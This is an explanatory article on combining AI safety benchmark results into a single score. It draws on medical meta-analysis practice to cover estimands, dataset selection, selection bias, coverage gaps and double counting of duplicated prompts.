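# Merging AI safety benchmarks into one score: double counting, heterogeneity and weighting

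## Safety benchmarks, aggregates and evidence synthesis

An AI safety benchmark is a standardised test of how readily an AI system does something harmful. In one common form, a tester sends a language model a fixed list of requests it should refuse, such as for bomb-making instructions, and counts the unsafe answers. Researchers have published around two hundred safety benchmarks, and people who build, buy or regulate AI systems often want a single result from several of them. To get one, they pool all the test questions or average the separate scores. Either result is called an *aggregate*. Medical researchers have combined clinical trials for decades, using methods called evidence synthesis. Much of their experience applies to benchmarks, though benchmarks differ from trials in ways that affect the calculations.

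### The parts of a benchmark

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, define a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that researchers share as a framework for comparing models. For safety work it helps to separate four parts. A *prompt* is one test input. The model under test gives a response to it. A *judge* then labels the response safe or unsafe; the judge may be a simple rule such as a keyword search, a trained classifier or another language model. Last comes the *unsafe-response rate*, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response:

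$$r = \frac{u}{n}$$

where $u$ is the number of unsafe responses and $n$ the number of prompts. Lower is better.

Terms vary between fields. Psychometricians call a prompt an "item". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" for a prompt and "evaluation" for a benchmark.

Safety benchmarks differ from tests of skill because what counts as unsafe is a value judgement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5 and GPT-2. GPT-5 is far more capable but may still be judged less safe, because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

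*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a large benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its official test set holds 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. A group of language models judges the responses, and people check a small share of the labels. The score is the percentage of responses that break the benchmark's rules, which MLCommons converts into one of five grades. "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% or less, or at most 12 of the 12,000 responses. The other four grades depend on the ratio of the tested system's rate to that of a reference system, which MLCommons defines from the best-scoring small open models. "Good", for instance, means between half and one and a half times the reference rate. Each hazard also gets its own grade.

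### Pooling prompts and averaging scores

Suppose an evaluator has $k$ datasets, and dataset $i$ gives $u_i$ unsafe responses to $n_i$ prompts. Merging the prompts into one pool and computing one rate gives

$$r_{\text{pool}} = \frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\, r_i, \qquad N = \sum_i n_i,$$

while averaging the finished scores gives

$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i .$$

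A pool is also a weighted average, as the right-hand side of the first line shows. Its weights are the sizes of the datasets, and a dataset's size may reflect only its makers' budget. The two formulas agree when all the datasets are the same size, as they are across the twelve hazards of AILuminate. When the sizes differ, the formulas can give different results and even rank two models in opposite orders.

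Pooling requires the prompts themselves, which lets an evaluator apply one judge to every response. Averaging requires only published figures, so the result depends on whatever judge and definition each source used. This is risky because metrics with the same name often measure different things. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues metric definitions and finds three benchmarks that each report a "safety score". One score depends on whether the model withholds forbidden information, another measures safety for particular users with equally weighted components, and the third is a weighted measure of medical safety. An average of the three would have no clear unit.

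### Why evaluators merge

The field is large and has few agreed standards. Solanke lists 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, including 57 in 2023, the peak year. Yu and colleagues review 210. Many benchmarks are almost certainly in both lists, so adding the totals would count them twice. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks just for agents (systems that use tools or run code), all published between April 2023 and March 2026. By Solanke's count, new releases fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Only 7 of Solanke's 195 benchmarks reach the catalogue's "Popular" tier, which requires a benchmark to be widely cited or a community standard.

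An evaluator therefore has many tests to choose from and no obvious default. NAAIMES advises evaluators to begin by surveying public benchmarks, and notes that testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot comes with many already installed. The guide deals mainly with capability tests, but the same software runs safety tests. Once the software is set up, running a dozen benchmarks takes little more human effort than running one, and the evaluator ends up with a dozen percentages.

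Someone then has to use the benchmark results to make a decision. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a single top-level grade for non-technical users who face yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release or buy a system. Regulators have similar needs. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a fundamental part in how the EU's AI Act identifies general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

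Merging has a statistical attraction too, since a rate from a small dataset is imprecise. If a model gives 12 unsafe responses to 100 prompts, the usual standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100}} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 18%. More prompts narrow that interval, provided that they bring new evidence. More sources also cover more kinds of harm.

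In 166 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, the main or only metric is the percentage of responses that pass or fail, which makes the scores look easy to average. Yu and colleagues criticise this metric because it counts a mildly rude reply the same as a usable poison recipe, and because benchmarks typically report it without a confidence interval. Someone who averages the scores therefore often cannot tell how precise any of them is.

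### Evidence synthesis

Medicine has a fuller procedure for this kind of work. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition of a *systematic review* as a review that uses explicit, systematic methods to collate and synthesise the findings of studies that address a clearly formulated question. PRISMA is the standard checklist and flow diagram for reporting such reviews. Some reviews also include a *meta-analysis*, a statistical step that combines the numerical results of two or more studies.

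Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain the calculation in a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of health research. It usually has two stages. The reviewers first compute the same summary statistic for every study, for example the ratio of the death rate among treated patients to the rate among untreated ones. They then take a weighted average,

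$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the estimate from study $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. A very common choice of weight is one divided by the square of the estimate's standard error, so that large, precise studies count for more. Some versions assume that every study estimates one true value, and others allow the true value to vary from study to study.

Deeks and colleagues list benefits of meta-analysis that resemble the reasons for merging benchmarks. It can improve precision, answer questions that no single study addressed, and help to settle apparent conflicts between studies. It can also "mislead seriously". Their chapter opens with a section titled "Do not start here!", because the average means little unless the reviewers have first framed the question, set rules for which studies qualify, and considered how each study might be biased. The temptation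 to start with the average is probably stronger in benchmarking, since benchmarks already report their results as percentages.

Evidence synthesis distinguishes studies from reports, and the distinction matters a great deal for benchmarks. A *study* is an investigation with a defined group of participants, and a *report* is a document about it. One trial may produce a protocol, a journal article on the main result, another on side effects and several conference abstracts. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, make the study the unit of a review and say it is wrong to treat several reports of one study as several studies. Reviewers should still keep the extra reports, which may contain useful details of design, but they should count the patients only once.

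Merging benchmarks is roughly analogous to evidence synthesis. A *source dataset* is a published benchmark that goes into a merged collection, and a *derived dataset* is one that copies or rewrites prompts from an earlier dataset.

| Evidence synthesis | Merged safety benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Source dataset |
| Patient | Prompt |
| Outcome recorded for a patient | Judge's label on a response |
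| Result of a trial | Unsafe-response rate on a dataset |
| Duplicate report of a trial | Derived dataset |
| Individual participant data | Log of every prompt, response and label |
| Systematic review | Documented search for and selection of datasets |
| Meta-analysis | Calculation of the aggregate |

Derived datasets are common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, including some on safety, and found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. For 7.7%, another benchmark was the only source. A derived dataset is only loosely comparable to a duplicate report, however, because it may mix old prompts with new ones. Excluding it removes the new prompts along with the copies.

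The meta-analyses in the Cochrane chapter combine comparisons, such as treated patients against untreated ones, whereas an unsafe-response rate has no control group. The closest benchmarking equivalent to a treatment effect is the difference between two models' results on the same prompts.

### Where the comparison fails

Trial patients are seldom a random sample of everyone with a disease, but they exist independently of the trial, and a doctor can compare them with the patients in a particular hospital. Most benchmark prompts were written for a test. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% included handcrafted items and 31.2% included items generated by a language model, while only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their content. Contractors wrote AILuminate's prompts to a specification and spread them evenly over the hazards, whereas real queries are spread very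 unevenly. Yu and colleagues report that in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, sexual content accounts for about 5.9% of queries and self-harm for 0.05%.

A margin of error on a benchmark score needs an explanation of what it refers to. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Error bars are wider for the second because they also account for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Sampled patients come from a real population, but for handwritten prompts the wider population is something like "the prompts that this team might have written instead", which is hard to define and may not resemble what users ask.

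Merged benchmarks also differ from meta-analyses in that their sources are more likely to share errors. Each trial in a meta-analysis normally has its own patients and its own staff to record the outcomes, so an error in one trial need not recur in the next. In a merged benchmark, one model responds to the prompts from every source dataset, and often one judge labels all the responses. Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge the largest source of error they have observed. They designed theirs to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it too often labels safe responses as unsafe. A judge with that bias would tend to raise the measured rate of unsafe responses on every dataset. Adding another dataset would reduce the sampling error but would not remove the bias.

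Using the same prompts and the same judge makes it easier to compare models. If two models answer the same prompts, neither can look safer merely because it got easier ones. If the judge is too strict with both, part of the error cancels. Ghosh and colleagues rely on this cancellation when they grade systems against a reference that the same judge has scored.

The remaining difference, access to raw data, favours the benchmark evaluator. Most of the data in systematic reviews comes from journal articles. With data on individual patients, reviewers could redo the analysis in their own way, but Li and colleagues note that reviewers usually have to ask the original researchers for it and that access often takes a long time. A benchmark evaluator can usually download the prompts, run the model again, apply one judge throughout and log every response. The evaluator can then delete a copied prompt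 and recompute the rate in seconds, whereas a medical reviewer who has only two published averages can't remove the patients counted in both.

Outsiders cannot always rerun a benchmark exactly. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to them, and it withholds the make-up of the judge for a similar reason. A tenth of a separate practice set is public, and the rest is available on request. An outsider who wants to include AILuminate in an aggregate must therefore use either the published grade or the practice prompts with a different judge. Unmaintained code is a more common obstacle. Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale. A rerun may also give slightly different answers, since many models generate text partly at random.

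### Four pitfalls and an example

Double counting occurs when the same prompt enters an aggregate through two datasets and counts as two independent pieces of evidence. Near-duplicates, prompts so close in wording or intent that the second adds little to the first, have a similar effect and are harder to find because exact matching misses them. Heterogeneity means that the sources differ in the true quantity they measure, beyond what chance would produce. An extreme case is a collection that mixes tests of harmful compliance with tests of *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they look harmful. Weighting determines how much each source contributes. If an evaluator doesn't choose the weights, the dataset sizes or the averaging formula determine them.

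A hypothetical suite of four source datasets, A to D, illustrates these problems with numbers. Two models, X and Y, have answered every prompt. The counts cover the prompts left after removing duplicates.

| Dataset | Prompts | Unsafe responses, X | Rate, X | Unsafe responses, Y | Rate, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | 2% | 24 | 6% |
| B | 150 | 9 | 6% | 12 | 8% |
| C | 100 | 12 | 12% | 10 | 10% |
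| D | 200 | 60 | 30% | 44 | 22% |

X has the lower rate on A and B, and Y has the lower rate on C and D, so the order of the two models depends on how much weight each dataset gets. Both models do best on A, the largest dataset, and worst on D, which is half its size. X's rate is also more precise on A, where its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, than on C and D, where it is about 3.2 points. The models differ by sixteen responses on A, which is hard to attribute to chance, but by only two on C, which chance could easily produce.

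## Setting the question and selecting datasets

An evaluator should decide what the merged score should estimate before choosing its datasets. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, introduces a draft guide that follows this order. In the guide, evaluators define their objectives and select benchmarks, run the tests, and then analyse and report the results.

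### What the number should estimate

Statisticians call the target quantity the *estimand*. It has a unit and a denominator, for example "the share of harmful English requests from ordinary users to which the model gives an unsafe response". *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a survey on measuring visibility in AI-generated answers, separates the estimand from three easily confused concepts: the construct, which is the phenomenon of interest; the operationalisation, which turns the construct into observable situations and criteria; and the estimator, which is the rule for calculating a result from the data. Benchmarks usually come with prompts, a judge and a formula, but they tend to lack an estimand. Yu and colleagues found that scoring schemes rarely specify which real-world quantity they approximate.

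If the evaluator defines a population of requests in advance, adding a dataset changes the estimate, and perhaps its bias, but not the quantity being estimated. Without that definition, the collection itself determines what the score measures, so every added dataset changes it. Version 2 of such an aggregate is not comparable with version 1, even for the same model.

Two evaluators with reasonable aims can give quite different answers to each part of the question:

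| Part of the question | Company buying a help chatbot | Developer about to publish a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Abusive or dangerous advice | Usable help with weapons or serious crime |
| Users | The company's customers | Determined attackers |
| Attacks | None; plainly worded requests | Any known method, with repeated attempts |
| Languages | English | Any |
| Summary | Average over the requests customers send | Worst case over the methods of attack |

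A dataset of plainly worded requests suits the company but is of little use to the developer, because an attacker who is refused will try something else. The developer is better served by a dataset of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but using it would probably make the company's estimate too high.

Suppose that datasets A, B and C in the invented suite hold plainly worded requests and that D holds jailbreaks, all in English. The company would accept A, B and C. Pooled over those 650 prompts, model X has an unsafe-response rate of 4.5% and model Y one of 7.1%, so the company prefers X. The developer would accept only D, where X has a rate of 30% and Y one of 22%, and prefers Y. Neither has made a mistake. (If the developer had several jailbreak datasets and took the highest rate as the worst case, that figure would tend to be too high, since the highest of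 several noisy estimates usually owes something to chance.)

The mix of requests matters as well as the type. Let $p_c$ be the share of the relevant requests that fall in harm category $c$, and $r_c$ the model's true unsafe-response rate in that category. An average target and a worst-case target are then

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \sum_c p_c\, r_c, \qquad \theta_{\text{worst}} = \max_c r_c .$$

The table below shows how far these can diverge for two 2024 models. The data come from Yu and colleagues, who reprint refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark alongside the frequency of each category in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. As a rough measure, every failure to refuse counts as unsafe.

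| Category or summary | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 Instruct (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Sexual content | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Average, categories equal | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| Average, WildChat mix | 28.9% | 19.8% |
| Worst category | 31.2% | 20.7% |

Opus is safer if the four categories count equally, but Llama is safer in the worst case and for the mix of requests in WildChat, where sexual content makes up about 86% of the requests in these categories. Yu and colleagues remark that adjusting for prevalence preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, because the same number multiplies every model's rate, but not necessarily for a total over categories. They also warn that WildChat is a biased sample of users, so the 28.9% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

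Rankings sometimes stay the same when the target changes. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored 15 models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, against three targets fixed in advance. One weighted every subject equally, one weighted every question equally, and one gave double weight to 23 quantitative and scientific subjects. The ranking was the same under all three, although the scores changed. One would expect this if a model that is good at one subject tends to be good at the others. That tendency is less certain across safety categories, as Opus and Llama show.

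### Writing the protocol before seeing the scores

In medicine, reviewers write down the question and the rules for selecting studies in a *protocol* before they start. In item 24 of the 27-item PRISMA 2020 checklist, Page and colleagues ask authors to give the review's registration number or state that they did not register it, to say where readers can find the protocol or state that none exists, and to explain any later amendments.

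The suite shows why the timing matters. There are six ways to choose two of the four datasets. If the evaluator pools the prompts, X has the lower rate in three pairs (A with B, A with C, B with C), Y has the lower rate in two (B with D, C with D), and the models tie in A with D, at 68 unsafe responses each. Someone who has seen the scores can therefore make either model win and then find a respectable reason for the choice. This can happen without dishonesty, because people look harder for faults in a dataset when a model they favour does badly on it.

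Evaluators can seldom choose benchmarks without knowing any of the scores, because developers publish results on the well-known ones. They can still write and date selection criteria that refer only to features of a dataset, such as its language or type of attack. If they later change the criteria, they need to give an explanation that others can check.

### Eligibility, search and screening

Most of the advice on selection in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) also applies to datasets. For reviews of treatments, the paper recommends framing the question by population, intervention, comparator and outcome. In a merger of benchmarks, the population consists of requests, the intervention is the model in a stated configuration, the comparator is another model, and the outcome is the judge's label.

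Eligibility criteria follow from that question. For the suite, they might require single-turn English prompts that ask for help with harm, whether plainly or in disguise, and that are open to download. This question is broader than the company's or the developer's, so it admits all four datasets. It also excludes tests of over-refusal, on which a higher compliance rate is better.

In their medical guidance, Page and colleagues object to "no relevant outcome data" as a reason for exclusion, because it confuses studies that never measured the outcome with studies that measured it but did not report it. The same distinction is worth making when selecting datasets. A dataset with no self-harm prompts provides no evidence on self-harm. If a dataset contains such prompts but only a total is published, the evaluator can run them and compute the rate.

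Documenting a search means naming every source, giving the date each was last searched, and reproducing the full query. Reviewers can also test a search. In one example that Page and colleagues quote, medical reviewers built their query from five studies they already knew to be relevant, then confirmed that it found those five and three more. Someone merging benchmarks could list ten datasets that obviously belong and check whether the search returns them. If it misses two, it is probably also missing relevant datasets that aren't on the list.

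Screening comes next, usually first on titles and abstracts and then on full documents. Two people screening independently take more time than one but are less likely to overlook relevant studies. The checklist also calls for a list of studies that appeared to qualify but did not, with a reason for each. For a merged benchmark, this may be the most useful page in the report, since a reader who suspects that the evaluator left out an awkward dataset will look there first.

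### Counting datasets and prompts in the flow diagram

The PRISMA flow diagram shows how many items remain after each stage. It starts with *records*, which are titles or abstracts in an index, and ends with included studies. Merging prompts requires a second column that counts them, because a dataset can stay in while losing many of its prompts. Here is an invented flow for the suite.

| Stage | Datasets | Prompts |
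|---|---|---|
| Records found (65), less repeat listings (25) | 40 | – |
| Excluded on title and abstract | 22 | – |
| Examined in full | 18 | – |
| Excluded: prompts not public | 5 | – |
| Excluded: tests over-refusal | 4 | – |
| Excluded: no English prompts | 3 | – |
| Excluded: needs tools or several turns | 2 | – |
| Included | 4 | 1,150 |
| Prompts outside the criteria | – | 100 |
| Duplicate and near-duplicate prompts | – | 200 |
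| Merged collection | 4 | 850 |

After the inclusion stage, the number of datasets stays the same, but the number of prompts falls by 26%. Reporting only "four datasets" would hide that loss, and reporting only "850 prompts" would hide the 36 candidate datasets that dropped out. The 25 repeat listings and the 200 duplicate prompts are separate problems. A repeat listing is one dataset that appears in two catalogues, and removing the repeat loses nothing. Duplicate prompts appear in otherwise different datasets and take more work to find.

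Reporting a selection fully does not make it a good one. Page and colleagues write that PRISMA is not a guide to conducting a review, and that nobody should use it to assess a review's quality, for which other tools exist. An evaluator could openly report choosing the five most cited English datasets on which the sponsor's model scored below 5%. The report would satisfy the selection items, and readers could see the problem, but the aggregate would still be worthless for comparing models. The evidence for the checklist is similarly modest. Observational studies associate the 2009 version with more complete reporting.

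### How published reviews found their datasets

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets first published between June 2018 and 17 December 2024. They began in January 2024 with a website listing 44 datasets that they knew of or found in earlier work. Publicity on Twitter and Reddit brought in suggestions for another 51. They then checked the papers behind those 95 for references to other datasets, did the same for each new dataset, and found 49 more.

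The specialists' opening list contained less than a third of the final collection, so an evaluator who picks datasets from memory will probably miss many too.

They included text datasets, in any language, that were available on GitHub or Hugging Face and could be used to prompt a chatbot. They excluded images, audio, code generation and general tests of ability. Two authors reviewed each candidate, and the project's repository lists the exclusions with reasons. They deliberately defined safety broadly, including social bias, moral values and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear) as well as harmful requests. The collection is therefore a good place to start a search, but it shouldn't be merged whole. The datasets range from 40 prompts to 21.5 million, and the largest is a survey of world values, so pooling every prompt would mostly measure how models answer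 that survey.

Röttger and colleagues rejected keyword searching because, they argue, combinations of "language model", "safety" and "dataset" return thousands of results and still miss relevant datasets that never use the word "safety". Yu and colleagues did use keywords for their review of 210 benchmarks. They searched major machine-learning, language and fairness conferences and the preprint server arXiv for titles or abstracts that contained "benchmark" and at least one term from a list including "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "adversarial". They then filtered the results by hand and kept papers in English.

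Each method has a drawback. A keyword query is repeatable, but this one misses any dataset called a "test suite" or a "corpus". Suggestions from social media depend on who was reading that week, and reference lists lead to older work that people already cite. For a merger, it seems sensible to use both methods, starting with the existing catalogues and running a new search for anything newer.

When to stop adding benchmarks also depends on the purpose. Yu and colleagues coded benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, at about 160, then continued to 210 to confirm it. This rule is reasonable for describing how a field works, and they advise readers to treat their exact counts as indicative. It would be a bad rule for a merger, because a benchmark that uses a familiar method may still contain prompts that change the result.

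Which datasets to exclude also depends on the question. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules for AI agents, assessed 413 papers and classified 80 benchmarks. It excluded 23 others as out of scope, among them extensions that added data or metrics to an included benchmark without changing its safety policy. The study aimed to classify policies, so these extensions added nothing, but an evaluator pooling prompts might want their new data.

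*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* has a method for handling borderline cases that others could copy. In addition to its 40 core benchmarks, it lists five adjacent ones, marks them in the coverage table, and excludes them from the summary counts.

Solanke's *AISafetyBenchExplorer* is most useful at the eligibility stage. The catalogue records metric definitions and details such as each benchmark's language, sample count and licence, and whether its code and data are available. An evaluator can use these details to apply many criteria before reading any papers.

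A careful review can also conclude that its sources' results should not be merged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in safety evaluation, followed PRISMA 2020 and covered English-language work from January 2018 to June 2026. It reports no pooled estimate because its sources differed too much in benchmarks, threat models and judges for one to be meaningful. Its protocol and search records are available only on request from the corresponding author, which makes its selection of sources harder to check than if they were published.

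### Selection bias

Evaluators choose datasets for reasons that have little to do with the question, most commonly because others have used them. Röttger and colleagues examined nine popular benchmark suites, three of them devoted to safety. Together, the suites used 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one suite. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, appeared in four, and no other dataset appeared in more than three. Two suites can therefore both be presented as measures of safety while sharing almost no prompts, and their rankings may disagree only because they use different datasets.

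They also looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries of a chatbot leaderboard in July 2024. Across all these releases, developers had reported results on only 14 open safety datasets. The five most used dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the 144 datasets came out in 2023 or later. Two of the five, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, test a model by having it continue a snippet of text, which is not how people use a chatbot. Popularity is weak evidence of quality. Solanke notes that AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations although its paper remains a preprint.

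Choosing datasets by availability may also make recent models look safer than they are, because developers may have trained them on old public prompts, deliberately or by accident. The size of this effect probably varies between models, so it is a problem for rankings as well as for absolute rates.

English dominates the catalogues of safety datasets. It is the only language in 113 of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues collected and in 165 of Solanke's 195. Some reviews also exclude papers that aren't written in English. An aggregate built from these sources can support claims about English requests, but claims about "users" in general need evidence from other languages. Translating English prompts supplies only part of that evidence, because what people consider harmful also varies between cultures.

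Even among recent, open, English datasets, the choice of dataset affects the mix of harms. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped prompts from five such datasets by meaning and found six clusters, which the datasets covered unevenly. For example, a dataset from the company Gretel concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix on self-harm. Prompt length also varied, with a median of over 700 characters in those two datasets and between 55 and 136 in the other three. The cluster boundaries are rough, because the clusters overlap somewhat and a language model named each one from a handful of prompts. The imbalance is still large enough that swapping one dataset for another would change which harm dominates the score.

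Solanke recommends a coverage audit for any suite that supports claims about deployment. The audit checks how far the suite concentrates on one language, whether anyone maintains the datasets, whether several of them test the same failure, and whether their metrics are compatible. It takes little effort at the screening stage, when the evaluator can still add a dataset.

### Missing datasets and uncovered risks

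Medical reviewers worry about results they cannot find. Page and colleagues distinguish publication bias, where whole studies stay unpublished because their results were not statistically significant, from selective non-reporting, where a published study omits particular results for the same reason. Either can distort a meta-analysis, because the missing results differ systematically from the reported ones.

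Benchmarking has a problem similar to selective non-reporting. A developer who tests on ten datasets can publish only the best four scores. Of the 29 model releases, 13 reported no safety evaluation, and 11 of the 16 that did report one used undisclosed proprietary data. An evaluator can avoid depending on developers' choices about which scores to publish by rerunning the models on every eligible dataset instead of averaging published scores.

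The datasets themselves may be subject to publication bias. A new benchmark attracts more interest if current models fail it, so authors may drop prompts, or abandon whole projects, when every model refuses. Published datasets would then overstate how often models misbehave on an ordinary harmful request. This is plausible but hard to test without a record of abandoned datasets.

Datasets that nobody has tried to write leave a larger gap than unpublished trials, because an untested risk has no results at all. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 170 of the 210 benchmarks, or 81%, tested only predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 tested for new forms of known risks, five covered problems that are well documented elsewhere but usually missing from safety tests, and two tested for wholly unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 benchmarks specified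 which risks they did not cover.

Merging helps where the gaps in different sources do not coincide. Röttger and colleagues point out that TrustLLM, the broadest of the nine suites, has no test of sycophancy or of knowledge about chemical weapons, while another suite, the Evaluation Harness, has both. Combining the two would cover more than either. But merging can't supply evidence on a harm that every source omits, and a simple formula shows how much that can matter. Let $q$ be the share of the target requests that fall in categories no dataset covers, and $r$ the model's rate on the rest. The rate in the uncovered part could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate $\theta$ satisfies

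$$(1-q)\,r \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; (1-q)\,r + q .$$

Model X gave unsafe responses to 89 of the suite's 850 prompts, a rate of 10.5%. If that rate held for all the covered requests and a fifth of the target requests were uncovered, X's overall rate could be anywhere from 8.4% to 28.4%. More prompts in the covered categories would reduce the sampling error in $r$ but would not narrow that 20-point range. To narrow it, the evaluator must write prompts for the missing categories, argue from other evidence that the model behaves similarly there, or redefine the target to exclude them and rename the score to match. For risks that nobody has thought of yet, $q$ is unknown, so the evaluator cannot calculate even the range.

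## Tracing datasets built from earlier datasets

Datasets that pass every selection rule can still share prompts, because people who build benchmarks often start from earlier ones. An evaluator who merges them without checking where the prompts came from will count some prompts two or three times. This error has been measured best in medicine.

### Nine trials in 23 reports

Ondansetron is a drug that prevents and treats vomiting after surgery. While reviewing it, a group in Oxford noticed that one large trial had appeared in print three times. They then searched for every full report of a randomised trial of the drug in surgical patients, and *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis* (Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues, 1997) describes what they found.

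The search produced 84 reports, apparently of 84 trials, with 11,980 patients who had received ondansetron. But nine trials accounted for 23 of the reports, nine of them originals and 14 that repeated some or all of the same data. Without the repeats, there were 70 trials and 8,645 patients. Duplicates made up 17% of the reports and 28% of the patient data, so counting every report would overstate the number of patients by 39%.

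To see how this would affect a meta-analysis, the group took the comparison with the most duplication, a 4 mg intravenous dose against placebo, and calculated the *number needed to treat*. This is the number of patients who must receive the drug to prevent vomiting in one patient who would have vomited on placebo. It equals one divided by the difference in risk, so a smaller number means a more effective drug. If 60% of patients vomit on placebo and 40% on the drug, the difference is 0.2 and the number needed to treat is 5.

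| Reports combined | Reports | Number needed to treat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals without duplicates | 16 | 9.5 | 6.9 to 15 |
| Originals with duplicates | 3 | 3.9 | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| Duplicates of those three | 6 | 3.3 | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| All originals | 19 | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.9 |
| All originals and duplicates | 25 | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.6 |

Adding the six duplicates improved the number needed to treat from 6.4 to 4.9, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as a 23% overestimate of the drug's efficacy. (In terms of patients helped, the error is larger: the estimate rises from about 15.6 per 100 treated to 20.4, or by 31%.)

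Counting the repeated patients as new ones created false precision, because the interval narrowed although nobody had collected new data. This would have happened even if the repeated trials were typical. Repeating the trials also biased the estimate toward a larger benefit, since the three that reappeared had shown a much larger benefit than the other 16. Together, the two errors produced an interval of 4.4 to 5.6, which does not contain the estimate from the original reports.

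The 23% figure may not be typical, since it comes from one drug and the dose with the most duplication. The finding that the copies were well hidden is easier to generalise. Four pairs of matching reports had no author in common. One trial appeared in two languages. Some reports gave different patient numbers or a different anaesthetic, and others mixed the old data with data from another trial. The only hint of a link was a preliminary report's footnote mentioning a forthcoming paper.

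Tramèr and colleagues found the duplicates by comparing the reported data and then writing to the people involved. Authors confirmed the duplication of five trials, and the manufacturer confirmed a sixth. For two more, the authors did not reply, but the outcomes in the paired reports were identical. The manufacturer's list of studies was little help because it did not distinguish duplicates from originals.

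### How often it happens, and in what forms

A later study found far fewer duplicates. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2014) checked 1,194 articles used in 86 meta-analyses by Korean authors. Six articles (0.5%) were duplicates, and they affected six meta-analyses (about 7%). The team had enough data to recalculate two of the six. In one, the duplicate raised the average effect size from 2.01 to 2.14, and in the other it made no difference.

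The two studies are not directly comparable because Tramèr and colleagues counted duplicates in the published literature, whereas Choi and colleagues counted those that remained after reviewers had chosen their articles. Choi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers had already removed most duplicates, in which case the low figure is partly evidence that checking works. They relied on their own judgement without asking the original authors, so they may have missed some well-disguised duplicates.

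Choi and colleagues sort duplicates into four patterns, which come from a 2004 study by von Elm and colleagues. Each has an equivalent in benchmarking:

| Pattern | Patients | Outcomes | Equivalent with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Same | Same | An old dataset under a new name |
| Fragmentation | Same | Different | The same prompts with a different judge |
| Imalas ("salami" backwards) | More | Same | Old prompts plus new ones |
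| Disaggregation | Fewer | Same | A subset of an old dataset |

AdvBench, a 2023 set of 520 harmful requests, has been reused both whole and in part. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the tests used in earlier papers on jailbreaks. One paper ran AdvBench and searched the answers for fixed phrases, another used a GPT model as the judge, and two others used a subset of 50 AdvBench prompts. An average of all four results for the same model would therefore draw on only one set of prompts.

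Reviewers can double count data even when the overlap is visible. *Overstating the evidence* (Senn, 2009) collects examples of this from leading medical journals. One meta-analysis of drugs for lung disease included a pooled analysis of two studies and also included one of those studies separately. Merging a large collection of safety prompts with one of its source datasets is the same mistake. The meta-analysis also included both the preliminary and final reports of a trial, which is like merging versions 1 and 2 of a benchmark.

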